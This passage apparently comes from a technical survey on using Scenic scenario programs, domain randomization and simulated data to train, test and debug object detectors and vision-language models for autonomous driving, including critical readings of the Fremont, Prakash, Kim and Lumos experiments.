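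Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor couldn't learn this because its data didn't include skid marks. Torfah and colleagues added them and lengthened the segments to 10 time steps. The new monitor switched to a backup controller after 10 steps on a marked stretch and returned control to TaxiNet afterwards. Fremont and colleagues had earlier superimposed a tyre mark on the runway and removed it from their program because its effect was negligible, but one artificial mark was evidently a poor substitute for long stretches of worn runway.

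A learned domain therefore depends on which features the engineers record and how often the program produces each condition. If a dangerous combination is rare in the simulations, the tree can misclassify it and still classify most of its training data correctly. Engineers can generate extra examples of it, but then the monitor's error rate on the training data no longer estimates its error rate in operation.

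In 2022, the same group applied the idea to driving and refined the monitor in rounds, using cases it had predicted wrongly. Torfah, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Monitor Ensembles for Operational Design Domains*, extended the work to groups of monitors, and Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, tried a variation of the method on three Scenic driving scenarios. All of these methods need a program that models the surroundings for simulation. When the objects around a system are largely unknown, nobody can write that program, and engineers would have to derive the safe conditions from sensor readings alone. Torfah and colleagues describe work on that problem as very preliminary.

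## How programs express domain randomization

If a simulator draws every traffic cone in the same shade of orange, a network trained on its images can learn to detect cones by that shade, and may then miss a faded cone on a real road. If the simulator instead picks a random colour for the cone in each image, colour no longer helps to find it. The network then has to rely on shape, and the real cone's colour is just one more variation.

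Domain randomization applies this reasoning to everything the simulator gets wrong, in the hope that reality falls within the range of variation. The reasoning holds only for properties the program varies. For example, random colours don't prepare a network for motion blur if every training image is sharp.

### Random textures and lights

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. Their program gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern. It also varied the lights, moved the camera slightly and added up to ten other objects as distractions. They used a simple renderer and did not aim for photorealism.

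The team tested the networks on 480 real photographs, 60 for each of eight geometric shapes. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so real photographs were still harder for the networks than another simulated variation. Using two of the most accurate networks, a robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on increasingly cluttered tables.

Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. Without distractor objects in the training scenes, the error on real tables with other objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

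The geometry varied much less than the appearance. The table had a fixed height, and the simulated camera stayed within a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box around a point near the real camera's position. The study therefore supports wide randomization of textures and lights but is weak evidence for randomizing layouts.

### Structured randomization

*Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018) applied domain randomization to car detection by placing objects at random positions in front of unrelated photographs. Some of the same NVIDIA researchers found that this worked for large cars but not for small ones. A distant car covers only a few pixels, so a detector needs the surroundings to recognize it, and a random background removes that context.

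Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, therefore made positions depend on context. Their generator first picks one of about 20 scenarios s, such as a rural two-lane road. It then draws global settings g, including the road's curves, the sun and the camera angle. These determine the strips c that make up the scene, such as lanes and sidewalks, and each object o goes on a suitable strip. Before rendering, the probability of a scene is

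p(s) × p(g | s) × ∏ p(c<sub>i</sub> | g) × ∏ p(o<sub>j</sub> | c<sub>i</sub>).

Unstructured randomization places objects without regard to the road layout, so a car is as likely to float in the sky as to stand in a lane. Scenic can make position depend on layout, as the NVIDIA generator does, because its `on road` specifier ties a car's position to the map. But the NVIDIA generator also draws a random number of vehicles for each lane, which ordinary Scenic code can't do.

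The researchers trained the same detector on several sets of synthetic images and tested it on 7,500 real images from KITTI, a driving dataset recorded in Karlsruhe. The scores are average precision, the detector's precision averaged over different levels of recall. A predicted box counted as correct if the area it shared with the labelled box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. The harder categories add cars that are smaller and more hidden.

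| Training images | Number | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured randomization | 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Structured randomization | 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |
| Virtual copy of KITTI scenes | 21,000 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Images from GTA V | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |

More images didn't make up for the lack of structure. On hard cases in a smaller test set, 100,000 unstructured images gave a score of 25.6, while 1,000 structured ones gave 43.7. Structured images also gave a higher score (52.5) than 70,000 real images from another driving dataset (45.6), but 6,000 real KITTI images gave 88.8.

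The two kinds of randomization differed in materials as well as placement. The unstructured images had random photographs as textures, while the structured ones had plausible paint and road surfaces, which may account for some of the gain. When Prakash and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the structured generator, removing random colour saturation caused the largest loss.

### One scene in three versions

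A small scene in Scenic shows what each kind of randomization assumes. It contains the camera car, one other car, and either clear weather or rain. All three versions start with these lines, plus a line that selects the map:

```
model scenic.simulators.carla.model
lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
ego = new Car on lane.centerline
```

The first version makes everything else uniform:

```
param weather = Uniform('ClearNoon', 'HardRainNoon')
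new Car offset by (Range(-5, 5), Range(10, 40)),
    facing Range(0, 360) deg,
    with regionContainedIn everywhere
```

The other car stands 10 to 40 metres ahead and up to 5 metres to either side, pointing in any direction. The last line switches off the library's rule that keeps vehicles on the road. This version assumes that a detector should recognize a car wherever it stands. On a straight two-lane road with lanes 3.5 metres wide and traffic on the right, about a third of the cars have their centre off the road. Fewer than 4% are on the road and point within 10 degrees of the direction of traffic. The detector may learn nothing useful from the surroundings and therefore miss small cars.

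The second version uses the road and lane:

```
param weather = Uniform('ClearNoon', 'HardRainNoon')
new Car following roadDirection for Range(10, 40),
    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
```

`following` starts at the camera car and moves along the direction of traffic, so the other car is ahead in the same lane even on a bend. Every image is now plausible, but none shows a parked, oncoming or crossing car. The detector may learn to detect cars only in the middle of the camera car's lane. When Prakash and colleagues restricted all vehicles to their lanes, they observed this kind of error, and detection got worse for parked cars and cars on side streets.

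The third version adds real frequencies. Suppose recordings from one city show rain in 8% of driving time and a gap of less than 20 metres in 60% of cases:

```
param weather = Discrete({'ClearNoon': 92, 'HardRainNoon': 8})
gap = Discrete({Range(10, 20): 60, Range(20, 40): 40})
new Car following roadDirection for gap,
    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
```

A test set from this program gives a better estimate of everyday performance in that city, provided the weights are right. But a training set from it contains few examples of rare conditions. Of 1,000 images, about 80 show rain and only 32 show rain with a gap of more than 20 metres, compared with about 333 in the second version. The program also draws weather and distance independently, although drivers may keep a larger gap in the rain.

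None of the three programs produces a night image, because both weather presets are set at noon. Widening the ranges in the code wouldn't produce one, since the programs don't vary the time of day.

### Randomizer libraries

Many engineers randomize scenes with a library tied to one renderer, commonly NVIDIA's Replicator for its Omniverse platform. The random values in NVIDIA's *Distribution Examples* work much like Scenic's. They can come from a uniform distribution, a normal distribution or a weighted choice, and a choice can select between other distributions. For example, weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 for red, green, blue and white give each object a 54% chance of being red.

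Replicator has special functions for relations between objects. In NVIDIA's *Scatter Examples*, one function spreads objects over a surface. The objects may overlap unless the user turns on collision checks, and the function raises an error if it can't find a valid arrangement in a reasonable time. A newer format, which describes scenes in text files, has "harmonizers" for values that several objects share or divide among themselves. In NVIDIA's example, a harmonizer makes three objects swap places at random by collecting a number from each, shuffling the numbers, and returning them. Another harmonizer packs objects into a box. A condition such as "the second car is visible from the first" would need custom code in Replicator, but takes one line in Scenic.

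BlenderProc and Kubric are Python libraries that render with the 3D program Blender. Their users write ordinary code to sample positions, and the libraries supply collision checks and physics. Infinigen, also based on Blender, builds whole rooms and landscapes from randomized rules. Its solver furnishes a room by repeatedly adding, moving and removing objects to satisfy realism constraints, which takes about 51 minutes on four processors (Yan, Raistrick and Deng, 2025, *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?*).

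| Tool | Constraints across objects | Stated distribution | Reuse across simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic | Any condition on the finished scene | For the whole scene | Yes, with a shared library such as the one for driving |
| Replicator | Collision checks, shared values, shuffling, packing | For each random value | No, Omniverse only |
| BlenderProc | Collision checks and physics; the rest in the user's code | For each random value | No, Blender only |
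| Kubric | Collision checks and physics; the rest in the user's code | For each random value | No, only the PyBullet physics engine and Blender |
| Infinigen | Realism constraints that a solver tries to satisfy | No, the result depends on the solver | Finished scenes can be exported |

The missing distribution matters most in testing, where the result depends on how often each kind of scene occurs. In training, engineers can judge images by how well a detector trained on them works on real ones. Even in training, though, a setting that seems technical can change the scenes. When Yan and colleagues gave Infinigen's solver fewer steps, it produced much emptier rooms, and they had to change the procedure to keep the rooms full.

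The same script may produce a different spread of materials after a software update. According to NVIDIA's *Release notes*, Isaac Sim 6.2.0, the robot simulator that includes Replicator 1.13.38, changed how some material settings use the standard deviation of a normal distribution.

Randomizer libraries are good at controlling appearance. Replicator can give a floor a new texture in every image, whereas a Scenic program can do so only if the simulator library exposes that setting. A randomizer library is more convenient for repeating the experiment by Tobin and colleagues, but Scenic needs less code to place cars in plausible traffic.

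### Tuning the distribution

Setting the ranges by hand is slow. *Towards Scaling Marine Perception with Synthetic Data* (2026) describes "repetitive trial and error" in choosing them for underwater images and presents a graphical tool to speed this up. An algorithm can instead adjust the distribution and measure the effect. *Learning To Simulate* (2018) tuned a simulator's parameters so that a model trained on the resulting images would be accurate on validation data.

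Kar, Prakash and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Sim*, went further and adjusted individual objects. Their method works as follows:

1. A hand-written scene grammar generates a street with cars, buildings, trees and pedestrians.
2. A neural network changes the positions and rotations of the cars, then the height of the camera, then the surroundings. It never adds or removes an object. Before tuning starts, it learns to reproduce each scene unchanged.
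3. The system renders the scenes and compares them with unlabelled real images. An existing image network turns each image into a list of features. The measure of difference is the average similarity among the synthetic images, plus that among the real ones, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. It is zero if the features have the same distribution in both groups. Because the renderer provides no gradients, the system estimates them by changing each value slightly and rendering again.
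4. A car detector trains on the synthetic images and takes a test on 100 labelled real ones. If its score beats the recent average, the network makes similar scenes more likely. Otherwise it makes them less likely.

On KITTI, tuning raised average precision from 63.7 to 66.7 for easy cases, from 63.7 to 66.3 for moderate ones and from 62.2 to 66.2 for hard ones. These scores require only 50% overlap, so they aren't comparable with those in the earlier table. Most of the gain came from matching the cars to the real images. The detector's own score, the signal in step 4, added less than one point.

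The 100 labelled images were more useful as training data. When Kar and colleagues trained a detector on the untuned scenes and then on those 100 images, it scored 71.3 on easy cases. When they started with the tuned scenes instead, it scored 72.4.

In crowded scenes, the network also sometimes moved two cars into exactly the same place, so that only one was visible. The comparison in step 3 did not distinguish the result from a normal street. Scenic's collision check would have rejected such a scene, which is a good reason to keep hard requirements in place while an algorithm adjusts the ranges. Cross-entropy search can also adjust a program's distribution, but people usually use it to find failures rather than useful training images.

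### Learned distributions in 2025 and 2026

Ma, Saxena and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *Active Generative Simulation*, though for robot arms rather than detectors. They first generated 800 simulated demonstrations with uniformly random camera angles, table colours, object positions and tasks. They then trained a second network to score each demonstration by how much it helped a robot controller predict real demonstrations. Finally, they generated new demonstrations with settings close to those that had scored well.

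With ten real demonstrations per task, the controllers trained on this targeted data completed 58 of 80 real trials. Controllers trained with uniformly random simulated data completed 23, fewer than the 26 completed by controllers trained on real data alone. When an expert matched the simulation settings by hand, the controllers completed 57. On two of the tasks, increasing the uniform data from 1,600 to 8,000 demonstrations didn't improve the results or made them worse. The method can't adjust anything outside the ranges its user provides, so it couldn't adjust lighting or background in these experiments.

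In driving, *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) uses a detector's weak points to decide what to generate next. Each round selects the 75 validation scenes with the lowest scores, finds similar scenes in the training data and creates variations of them. The final score comes from the same 150-scene validation set, so half of the test scenes influence each round of training data, and the improvement could be smaller on new roads.

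*Steerable Scene Generation with Post Training and Inference-Time Search* (2025) uses procedural rules to generate example scenes for robots, then replaces the rules with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into structured data. The model learns to produce similar scenes, and reinforcement learning or search steers it towards ones that suit a particular task. The project released more than 44 million scenes. Unlike a scenario program, such a model has no readable rules that an engineer could check for a missing condition.

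Some reported gains from synthetic data may come from longer training. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) points out that many methods train first on synthetic images and then on real ones, for twice as many passes as the comparison model. When the comparison model trained equally long, the advantage almost disappeared. The paper's own method still improved results under equal training, with fewer than 2% synthetic samples.

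### Wide or narrow distributions

Critics of wide randomization object that it wastes training on scenes that will never occur. The KITTI results and the robot trials support this objection, since in both, large amounts of unstructured data did worse than small amounts of relevant data. Rendering also takes a lot of computing time. The images for *FoundationStereo* (2025), a system that estimates depth from two cameras, took 48 graphics processors ten days to render.

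Narrow programs also have a drawback, because a detector can't learn from cases that the program's author didn't think of. When Prakash and colleagues generated only rural roads, the score on hard cases fell from 52.5 to 46.0. With only urban roads it fell to just 51.9, a difference that an author would have had trouble predicting.

Yan and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, also for depth from two cameras. They trained the same network on 5,000 image pairs from each version of their generator and measured the share of pixels with a large error. On an indoor benchmark, this share was 12.5% after training on realistic rooms alone, and 6.6% after adding 10 to 30 objects that float at random in the room. With the floating objects but no furniture, it was 8.4%, so realistic structure and implausible variety both helped. Using only chairs as floating objects lowered the indoor error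 to 5.3% but raised the error on KITTI's street scenes from 5.1% to 7.0%.

Detectors may show a similar trade-off. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025) used Replicator to make realistic, half-realistic and random images of warehouse pallets, and combined them with real photographs. Half-realistic images helped most on pallets like those in the real training photographs, while random images, with textures such as animal fur, helped most on pallets with unusual colours and positions. The evidence is weak because each test set had only 20 photographs and some differences were no larger than those between repeated runs.

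The more an engineer knows about the place of use, the narrower each range should be. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), detection of industrial parts improved when the simulated camera had the exact optical properties of the real one, and when random materials replaced textures chosen by hand. The camera was known in advance, but the exact look of a part's surface was not. For a roadside sensor, almost everything is known. The detectors in *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026) trained only on synthetic lidar data calibrated to the site, although real data helped to select the final models.

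If the system has to work in many places, its training images can come from several programs. Yan and colleagues got their most consistent results from equal parts of furnished rooms with floating objects, dense clouds of objects and natural landscapes. A Scenic user can similarly mix images from a structured program and a much wider one, using real images to compare different proportions. These real images should include unfamiliar places, because familiar ones favour the structured program.

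## Experiments on training, testing and debugging object detectors

Fremont and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments with scenario programs and an object detector for their 2019 PLDI paper on Scenic. They used SqueezeDet, a small convolutional network that detects cars in real time, and rendered all their own images in GTA V. A predicted box had to overlap the true box by more than 50% to count as correct. The researchers calculated precision and recall for each image and averaged them over the test set.

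### Bright days and rainy nights

The first experiment used four general programs, one each for scenes with one, two, three and four cars besides the camera car. Their only restriction was that every car face within 10 degrees of the road's direction. The researchers trained the network on 1,000 images from each program and tested it on another 50 from each. They then fixed the time and weather in the programs to produce two special test sets.

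| Test scenes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Sunny noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Rainy midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

Recall was about the same on rainy nights as on generic scenes, so the network still found the cars. Precision fell because the network drew extra boxes, either duplicates or boxes around something else. Recall doesn't count these errors, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

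Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too few images of rainy nights. With the current default weights in the GTA V library, about 100 of 4,000 images would show rainy nights. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by adding more images of rainy nights. They also changed the time and the weather together, so the result doesn't separate the effect of darkness from that of rain. Two more programs, one for dry midnights and one for rainy noons, would have separated the two effects.

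The generic test set contains 500 cars. With test sets of that size, chance could easily produce the 2.6-point gap between generic and sunny scenes, but not the 10-point drop on rainy nights.

### Training on partly hidden cars

For the second experiment, the researchers chose a case that they considered obviously hard, one car partly hidden behind another. In current syntax, and without the line that loads the GTA V library, their program looks like this:

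```
wiggle = Range(-10, 10) deg
ego = new Car with roadDeviation wiggle
c = new Car visible,
    with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)
leftRight = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(1.25, 2.75)
new Car beyond c by (leftRight, Range(4, 10)),
    with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)
```

The property `roadDeviation` is a car's angle to the direction of the road. `resample` draws a new value from the same distribution, so the three cars have independent angles. The last statement uses `beyond c` to put another car 4 to 10 metres past the car `c`, along the line of sight from the camera car, and 1.25 to 2.75 metres to one side.

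This makes overlap in the image likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose both cars are 1.8 metres wide, 4.5 metres long and parallel to the line of sight, and the first is 20 metres from the camera. If the second car is 7 metres farther away and 1.25 metres to the side, the first car's box covers about half the width of the second's. If the second car is instead 4 metres farther away and 2.75 metres to the side, the boxes don't overlap.

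The baseline was Driving in the Matrix, a dataset another group had made by taking screenshots at intervals while GTA V's own software drove around. Detectors trained on it had already worked well on real photographs. Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 of these images, then replaced a random 250 of them (5%) with images from the program and trained it again. They ran each version eight times with different selections of Matrix images.

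| Measure and test set | Trained on Matrix only | Trained on 95% Matrix, 5% overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, Matrix test | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Recall, Matrix test | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |
| Precision, overlapping cars | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Recall, overlapping cars | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6.1 points, and the scores on the Matrix test images stayed level. However, if the ± figures are standard deviations over the eight runs, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 0.7 to 11.5 points, and the small rise in recall could be due to chance. Average precision gives clearer evidence, as it rose from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2 on overlapping cars and barely changed on the Matrix images (36.1 and 36.0). All eight runs used the same 250 overlapping images, so the ± figures don't measure how much the result would vary with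 a new batch from the program.

The test images of overlapping cars came from the same program as the 250 training images, so the network may have improved by learning other features the two sets shared, such as showing exactly two cars. A second experiment makes this less likely. All of its images came from Scenic and showed two cars, but the baseline program placed the cars independently, so they overlapped much less. The researchers kept the training set at 1,000 images and varied the share of overlapping scenes.

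| Share of overlapping scenes | Precision, generic two-car test | Recall, generic two-car test | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 0.5 | 94.6 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 1.4 |
| 10% | 95.3 ± 2.1 | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 93.9 ± 2.5 | 86.9 ± 1.7 |
| 20% | 96.5 ± 0.7 | 96.0 ± 0.6 | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 89.7 ± 1.4 |
| 30% | 96.5 ± 0.9 | 96.5 ± 0.6 | 96.0 ± 1.6 | 90.1 ± 1.8 |

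In 400 test images with two overlapping cars each, the network missed about 143 cars when trained without the overlapping-car images and about 79 when those images made up 30% of the training set. Most of the gain came from the first 200 of these training images, and the last 100 added almost nothing.

The first experiment improved precision and the second mainly improved recall, although Fremont and colleagues describe the two as having the same result. Both support the claim that including a modest share of hard scenes in training improves detection in such scenes, with little or no loss of performance on others. However, an engineer can't use these results to predict which kind of error will become rarer.

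### Debugging a car detected three times

The third experiment started from a single image in which the network from the first experiment drew three boxes around one car, seen from behind at a slight angle. This gave a precision of 33.3% and a recall of 100%. To find the cause of the failure, the researchers wrote nine programs in three rounds. Each program kept some features of the scene fixed, varied others, and produced 150 test images.

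| Round | What the program varied | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| 1 | Background | 50.5% |
| 1 | Small changes in position, angle and colour | 62.8% |
| 2 | Position, with the car still close to the camera | 53.1% |
| 2 | Any position, same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| 2 | Any position and angle | 67.5% |
| 2 | Background, car model and colour | 61.3% |
| 3 | Position, with the car still close and at the same apparent angle | 52.4% |
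| 3 | Car model, with the car still close | 58.6% |

Recall stayed between 98.6% and 100%, so the network almost always found the car, and precision mainly reflects how many false detections it made. In the first round, changing the car's model and colour raised precision most. In the second, precision was higher when the angle varied as well as the position (67.5% against 58.9%). In the third, keeping the car close at the original angle lowered precision from 58.9% to 52.4%. For close cars, varying the model raised precision only slightly, from 53.1% to 58.6%. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed to the failure.

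The evidence for closeness is weaker than the evidence for model and colour. With 150 images per program, a difference of about 6 points is only around twice its standard error. The researchers also picked the original scene because the network failed on it, so almost any change would have raised precision above 33.3%.

The background may matter more than the experimenters concluded. Varying the car's model and colour raised precision from 33.3% to 80.3% against the original background, but only from 50.5% to 61.3% when the background varied too. The effect of model and colour therefore depended on the background, which programs that vary only one feature at a time can't reveal.

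The researchers then replaced 400 one-car images, 10% of the original training set, with one of three alternatives, retrained the network, and tested each retrained version on 400 generic images.

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Augmented copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

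Augmentation commonly enlarges a training set by altering existing images. This experiment augmented the image the detector had failed on by cropping its edges, mirroring half of the copies, and blurring them by random amounts. Precision fell, probably because the network overfitted to one scene. Augmentation normally applies to a whole training set, so the result is evidence against using 400 altered copies of one image, not against augmentation in general.

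The program for close cars, which left the car's model and angle free, worked better than the narrower program. Its gain of 4.5 points is promising but uncertain, since Fremont and colleagues report only one figure for each training set. In the overlap experiment, precision on the Matrix test images varied by 2 to 4 points between runs of the same set-up. The retraining figures also cover only generic scenes, so they don't show how much precision improved on the nine debugging programs.

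### How far the 2019 results extend

All the test images were rendered in GTA V. Because the renderer was the same throughout, the study can show that a change in the training distribution improved detection within the game, but not that the improvement carries over to real roads. For example, the network may have learned how GTA V draws the edge of a half-hidden car. The researchers could have tested this by running both versions of the network on real photographs of partly hidden cars. The retraining of TaxiNet in a different simulator is some evidence that the general approach is not specific to GTA V, but those tests also used synthetic images.

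SqueezeDet was small even in 2019, and its training sets had at most 5,000 images. A current detector already trained on millions of photographs may handle overlapping cars well without any special images, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to what an engineer should expect now. The debugging method depends less on the network. It needs only the detector's boxes and a simulator, so someone could write the same nine programs for any detector that fails on a simulated scene.

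The researchers also picked overlap as the hard case themselves and decided which features to vary in each round of debugging. The experiments therefore leave open how to find a weakness that nobody has thought of, though that doesn't weaken the result for overlapping cars.

### Rules that describe failures

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, automated part of this search. They again used SqueezeDet and GTA V, but let an algorithm look for the features that separate successes from failures:

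1. A Scenic program generates 950 scenes, and the researchers record the features of each one, such as the time, weather, and model, colour and position of every car. They add useful derived features, such as the distance between two cars.
2. The detector processes the rendered images. An image counts as correct if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, exceeds 0.8.
3. An algorithm learns rules that predict from the features whether an image is correct.
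4. The researchers add a rule to the original program as a requirement and generate new scenes. If the rule describes failures well, the detector should fail on most of them.

Under the threshold in step 2, the same error can make one image incorrect but not another, depending on how many cars the image contains. One extra box makes an image of one or two cars incorrect, since two cars and three boxes give a precision of 2/3 and an F1 score of exactly 0.8. An image of four cars passes with one extra box, and also with one missed car (F1 = 0.86), even if that car is the one cutting in ahead, which is the most dangerous one to miss.

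For step 3, Kim and colleagues compared decision trees with anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions, found by starting from one example, under which a prediction almost always stays the same. Finding anchors requires many predictions and rendering is slow, so they first trained a separate model to predict the detector's success directly from the scene features. They also tried a version that used the detector's internal activations to divide successes and failures into smaller groups before learning the rules.

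The next table gives the best result for each scenario. The success rates come from held-out test images that satisfy the rule, and the failure rates from 500 new images.

| Scenario | Success rate, before and after adding a rule for successes | Failure rate, before and after adding a rule for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Car intruding across a traffic island | 65.3% → 89.4% | 34.7% → 87.2% |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 72.3% → 82.3% | 27.7% → 44.9% |
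| Three cars merging, with the sun ahead | 61.7% → 79.4% | 38.3% → 83.4% |
| Car suddenly changing lanes, with another crossing the centre line | 89.6% → 96.2% | 10.4% → 57.3% |

In the first scenario, the best rule for failures combined a limit on the car's map position, a distance of at most 8.84 metres and one car model, the Pranger. The best rule for successes was equivalent to a distance of more than 11 metres. Fremont and colleagues had also found that the network had trouble with close cars. The two studies share a simulator and a detector design, so the weakness may be specific to that combination.

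Other rules are harder to interpret. The best failure rule for the fourth scenario requires three specific car models and limits some of their colour values. If a program draws each model independently from the 14 that Kim and colleagues list, only 1 scene in 2,744 has the right three, before the colour limits apply. The detector failed on 57.3% of the new images, so the rule does predict failures, but it describes a tiny part of the scenario and does not explain why the failures occur. On held-out images, Kim and colleagues found that the failure rules covered very few of the failures, and in some cases none.

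In the junction scenario, GTA V added pedestrians near the camera that were not in the program, and the detector often labelled them as cars. The game provided no data on these pedestrians, so the failure rules could not include them, since rules can use only recorded features. Anchors gave the best failure rules in the other three scenarios but did no better than decision trees in this one, and Kim and colleagues suspect the pedestrians are the reason. They proposed moving to CARLA, where users have more control over what appears.

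They also fixed the camera's position and direction in every scenario and used only uniform distributions. This made patterns easier to find, so the same method may give weaker rules for a program that covers a whole city. They measured how well the rules predicted failures but did not retrain the detector on scenes generated from them.

Fahmy (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, presented SEDE, a method that starts from real images on which a network failed. A genetic algorithm adjusts a simulator until its images resemble the real ones. A second algorithm then finds rules for the simulator's settings, and images that follow these rules become new training data. For networks that monitor the inside of a car, retraining raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. SEDE doesn't use a scenario language, but its rules could serve as requirements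 in a scenario program if the simulator exposed the same settings.

### Lidar and vision-language models

Few studies since then have tested current perception models on scenes from a scenario program, and no one appears to have repeated the overlap experiment with a modern detector. Recent research with Scenic has focused on whole driving systems, as *ScenicRules* does, or on finding real recordings that match a program, as Kim and colleagues did in 2025.

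The closest work on lidar doesn't use a scenario language. In *A LiDAR Point Cloud Generator*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2018), several of whom also worked on Scenic, extracted labelled lidar data from a computer game. Adding these data to the training set improved a network's accuracy at assigning lidar points to objects by 9%. The researchers also let users set up particular scenes to look for blind spots, then retrained the network on the scenes where it failed. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) trains lidar detectors on data from CARLA and applies them to real recordings, which the SqueezeDet study did not do. It controls the simulator with a custom Python script, so it supports the use of simulated lidar data but provides no evidence about scenario programs.

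Scenic was used in a recent test of vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a language for specifying such tests and use Scenic with CARLA to produce the driving images. They tested two models, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on three questions in clear weather and heavy rain, with 200 samples for each combination. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the probability of a correct answer.

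| Question | Model | Clear noon | Heavy rain at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

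The correct answer to the first question was always yes, because the road was clear. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on it fell from 83.2% to 6.0% in rain, which Chaudhary and colleagues call a critical safety risk. But both models did better in rain on the question about stopping, where the correct answer depended on whether a barrier stood ahead. This suggests that rain made the models more cautious, not just worse at seeing. In one example, Qwen2-VL advised against the turn because of poor visibility. That answer counts as wrong, but it is less dangerous than an answer from Llava that the road was clear when a barrier blocked it.

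Reporting the results separately for scenes with and without a barrier would help distinguish caution from poor perception, because a model that always recommends stopping is right in every scene with a barrier and wrong in all the others. Both models are small and several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment does show that a scenario program can test a model that outputs text, as long as the program's values determine the correct answer.

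*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) does more to check its results against reality, although it does not study a scenario language. Its method, ISU-Test, searches rendered scenes of car interiors for ones that cause errors. It found failures at a substantially higher rate than random testing on both open-source and industrial systems, and most of the simulated failures also occurred in real settings.

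## How formal specifications select scenes and expose failures

Software that searches for failures needs an exact definition of failure. Temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about time, can express that definition using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Scenic programs also use temporal logic formulas to choose which simulations to keep.

Suppose a formula states that a vehicle always stays more than 5 metres from a crossing car. If the formula is the specification for the system under test, a simulation in which the gap shrinks to 3 metres is a failure, and the engineer saves it for analysis. If the formula is a requirement in a Scenic program, Scenic discards that simulation and starts another. An engineer who mistakenly writes a safety rule as a requirement will therefore measure a failure rate of zero, even if the vehicle drives badly.

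### Behaviours

In Scenic, a moving object can have a behaviour, which is code that chooses its actions during the simulation. This one makes a parked car pull out:

```
behavior PullOut():
    gap = Range(10, 20)
    while (distance from self to ego) > gap:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
```

The car stands still until the ego car is closer than `gap`, then follows its lane. Scenic draws `gap` when the behaviour starts, not when it samples the scene, so two simulations of the same scene can differ.

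At every time step, Scenic collects every object's actions and sends them to the simulator, which advances by one step. CARLA's documentation gives a default step of 0.1 seconds for Scenic programs. Scenic checks requirements only once per step. With that step, two cars approaching each other at a combined 30 metres per second get 3 metres closer between checks, so a requirement on their distance can miss a brief violation.

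### Temporal requirements as a filter

Scenic 2 had only two temporal requirements, `require always` and `require eventually`. For anything else, users had to write a monitor, a piece of code that runs alongside the simulation and tracks events. Vin and colleagues mention an eight-line monitor for the order in which three cars enter an intersection. Scenic 3 can express that rule in one statement because it accepts any formula in linear temporal logic, including those with "next" and "until".

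The Scenic requirement for the crossing car hidden by buildings is `(not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75`. The car must be out of the ego vehicle's sight at every step before the car comes within 75 metres. If it appears at 120 metres, Scenic discards the simulation. Under the usual meaning of "until", the car must also come within 75 metres at some point.

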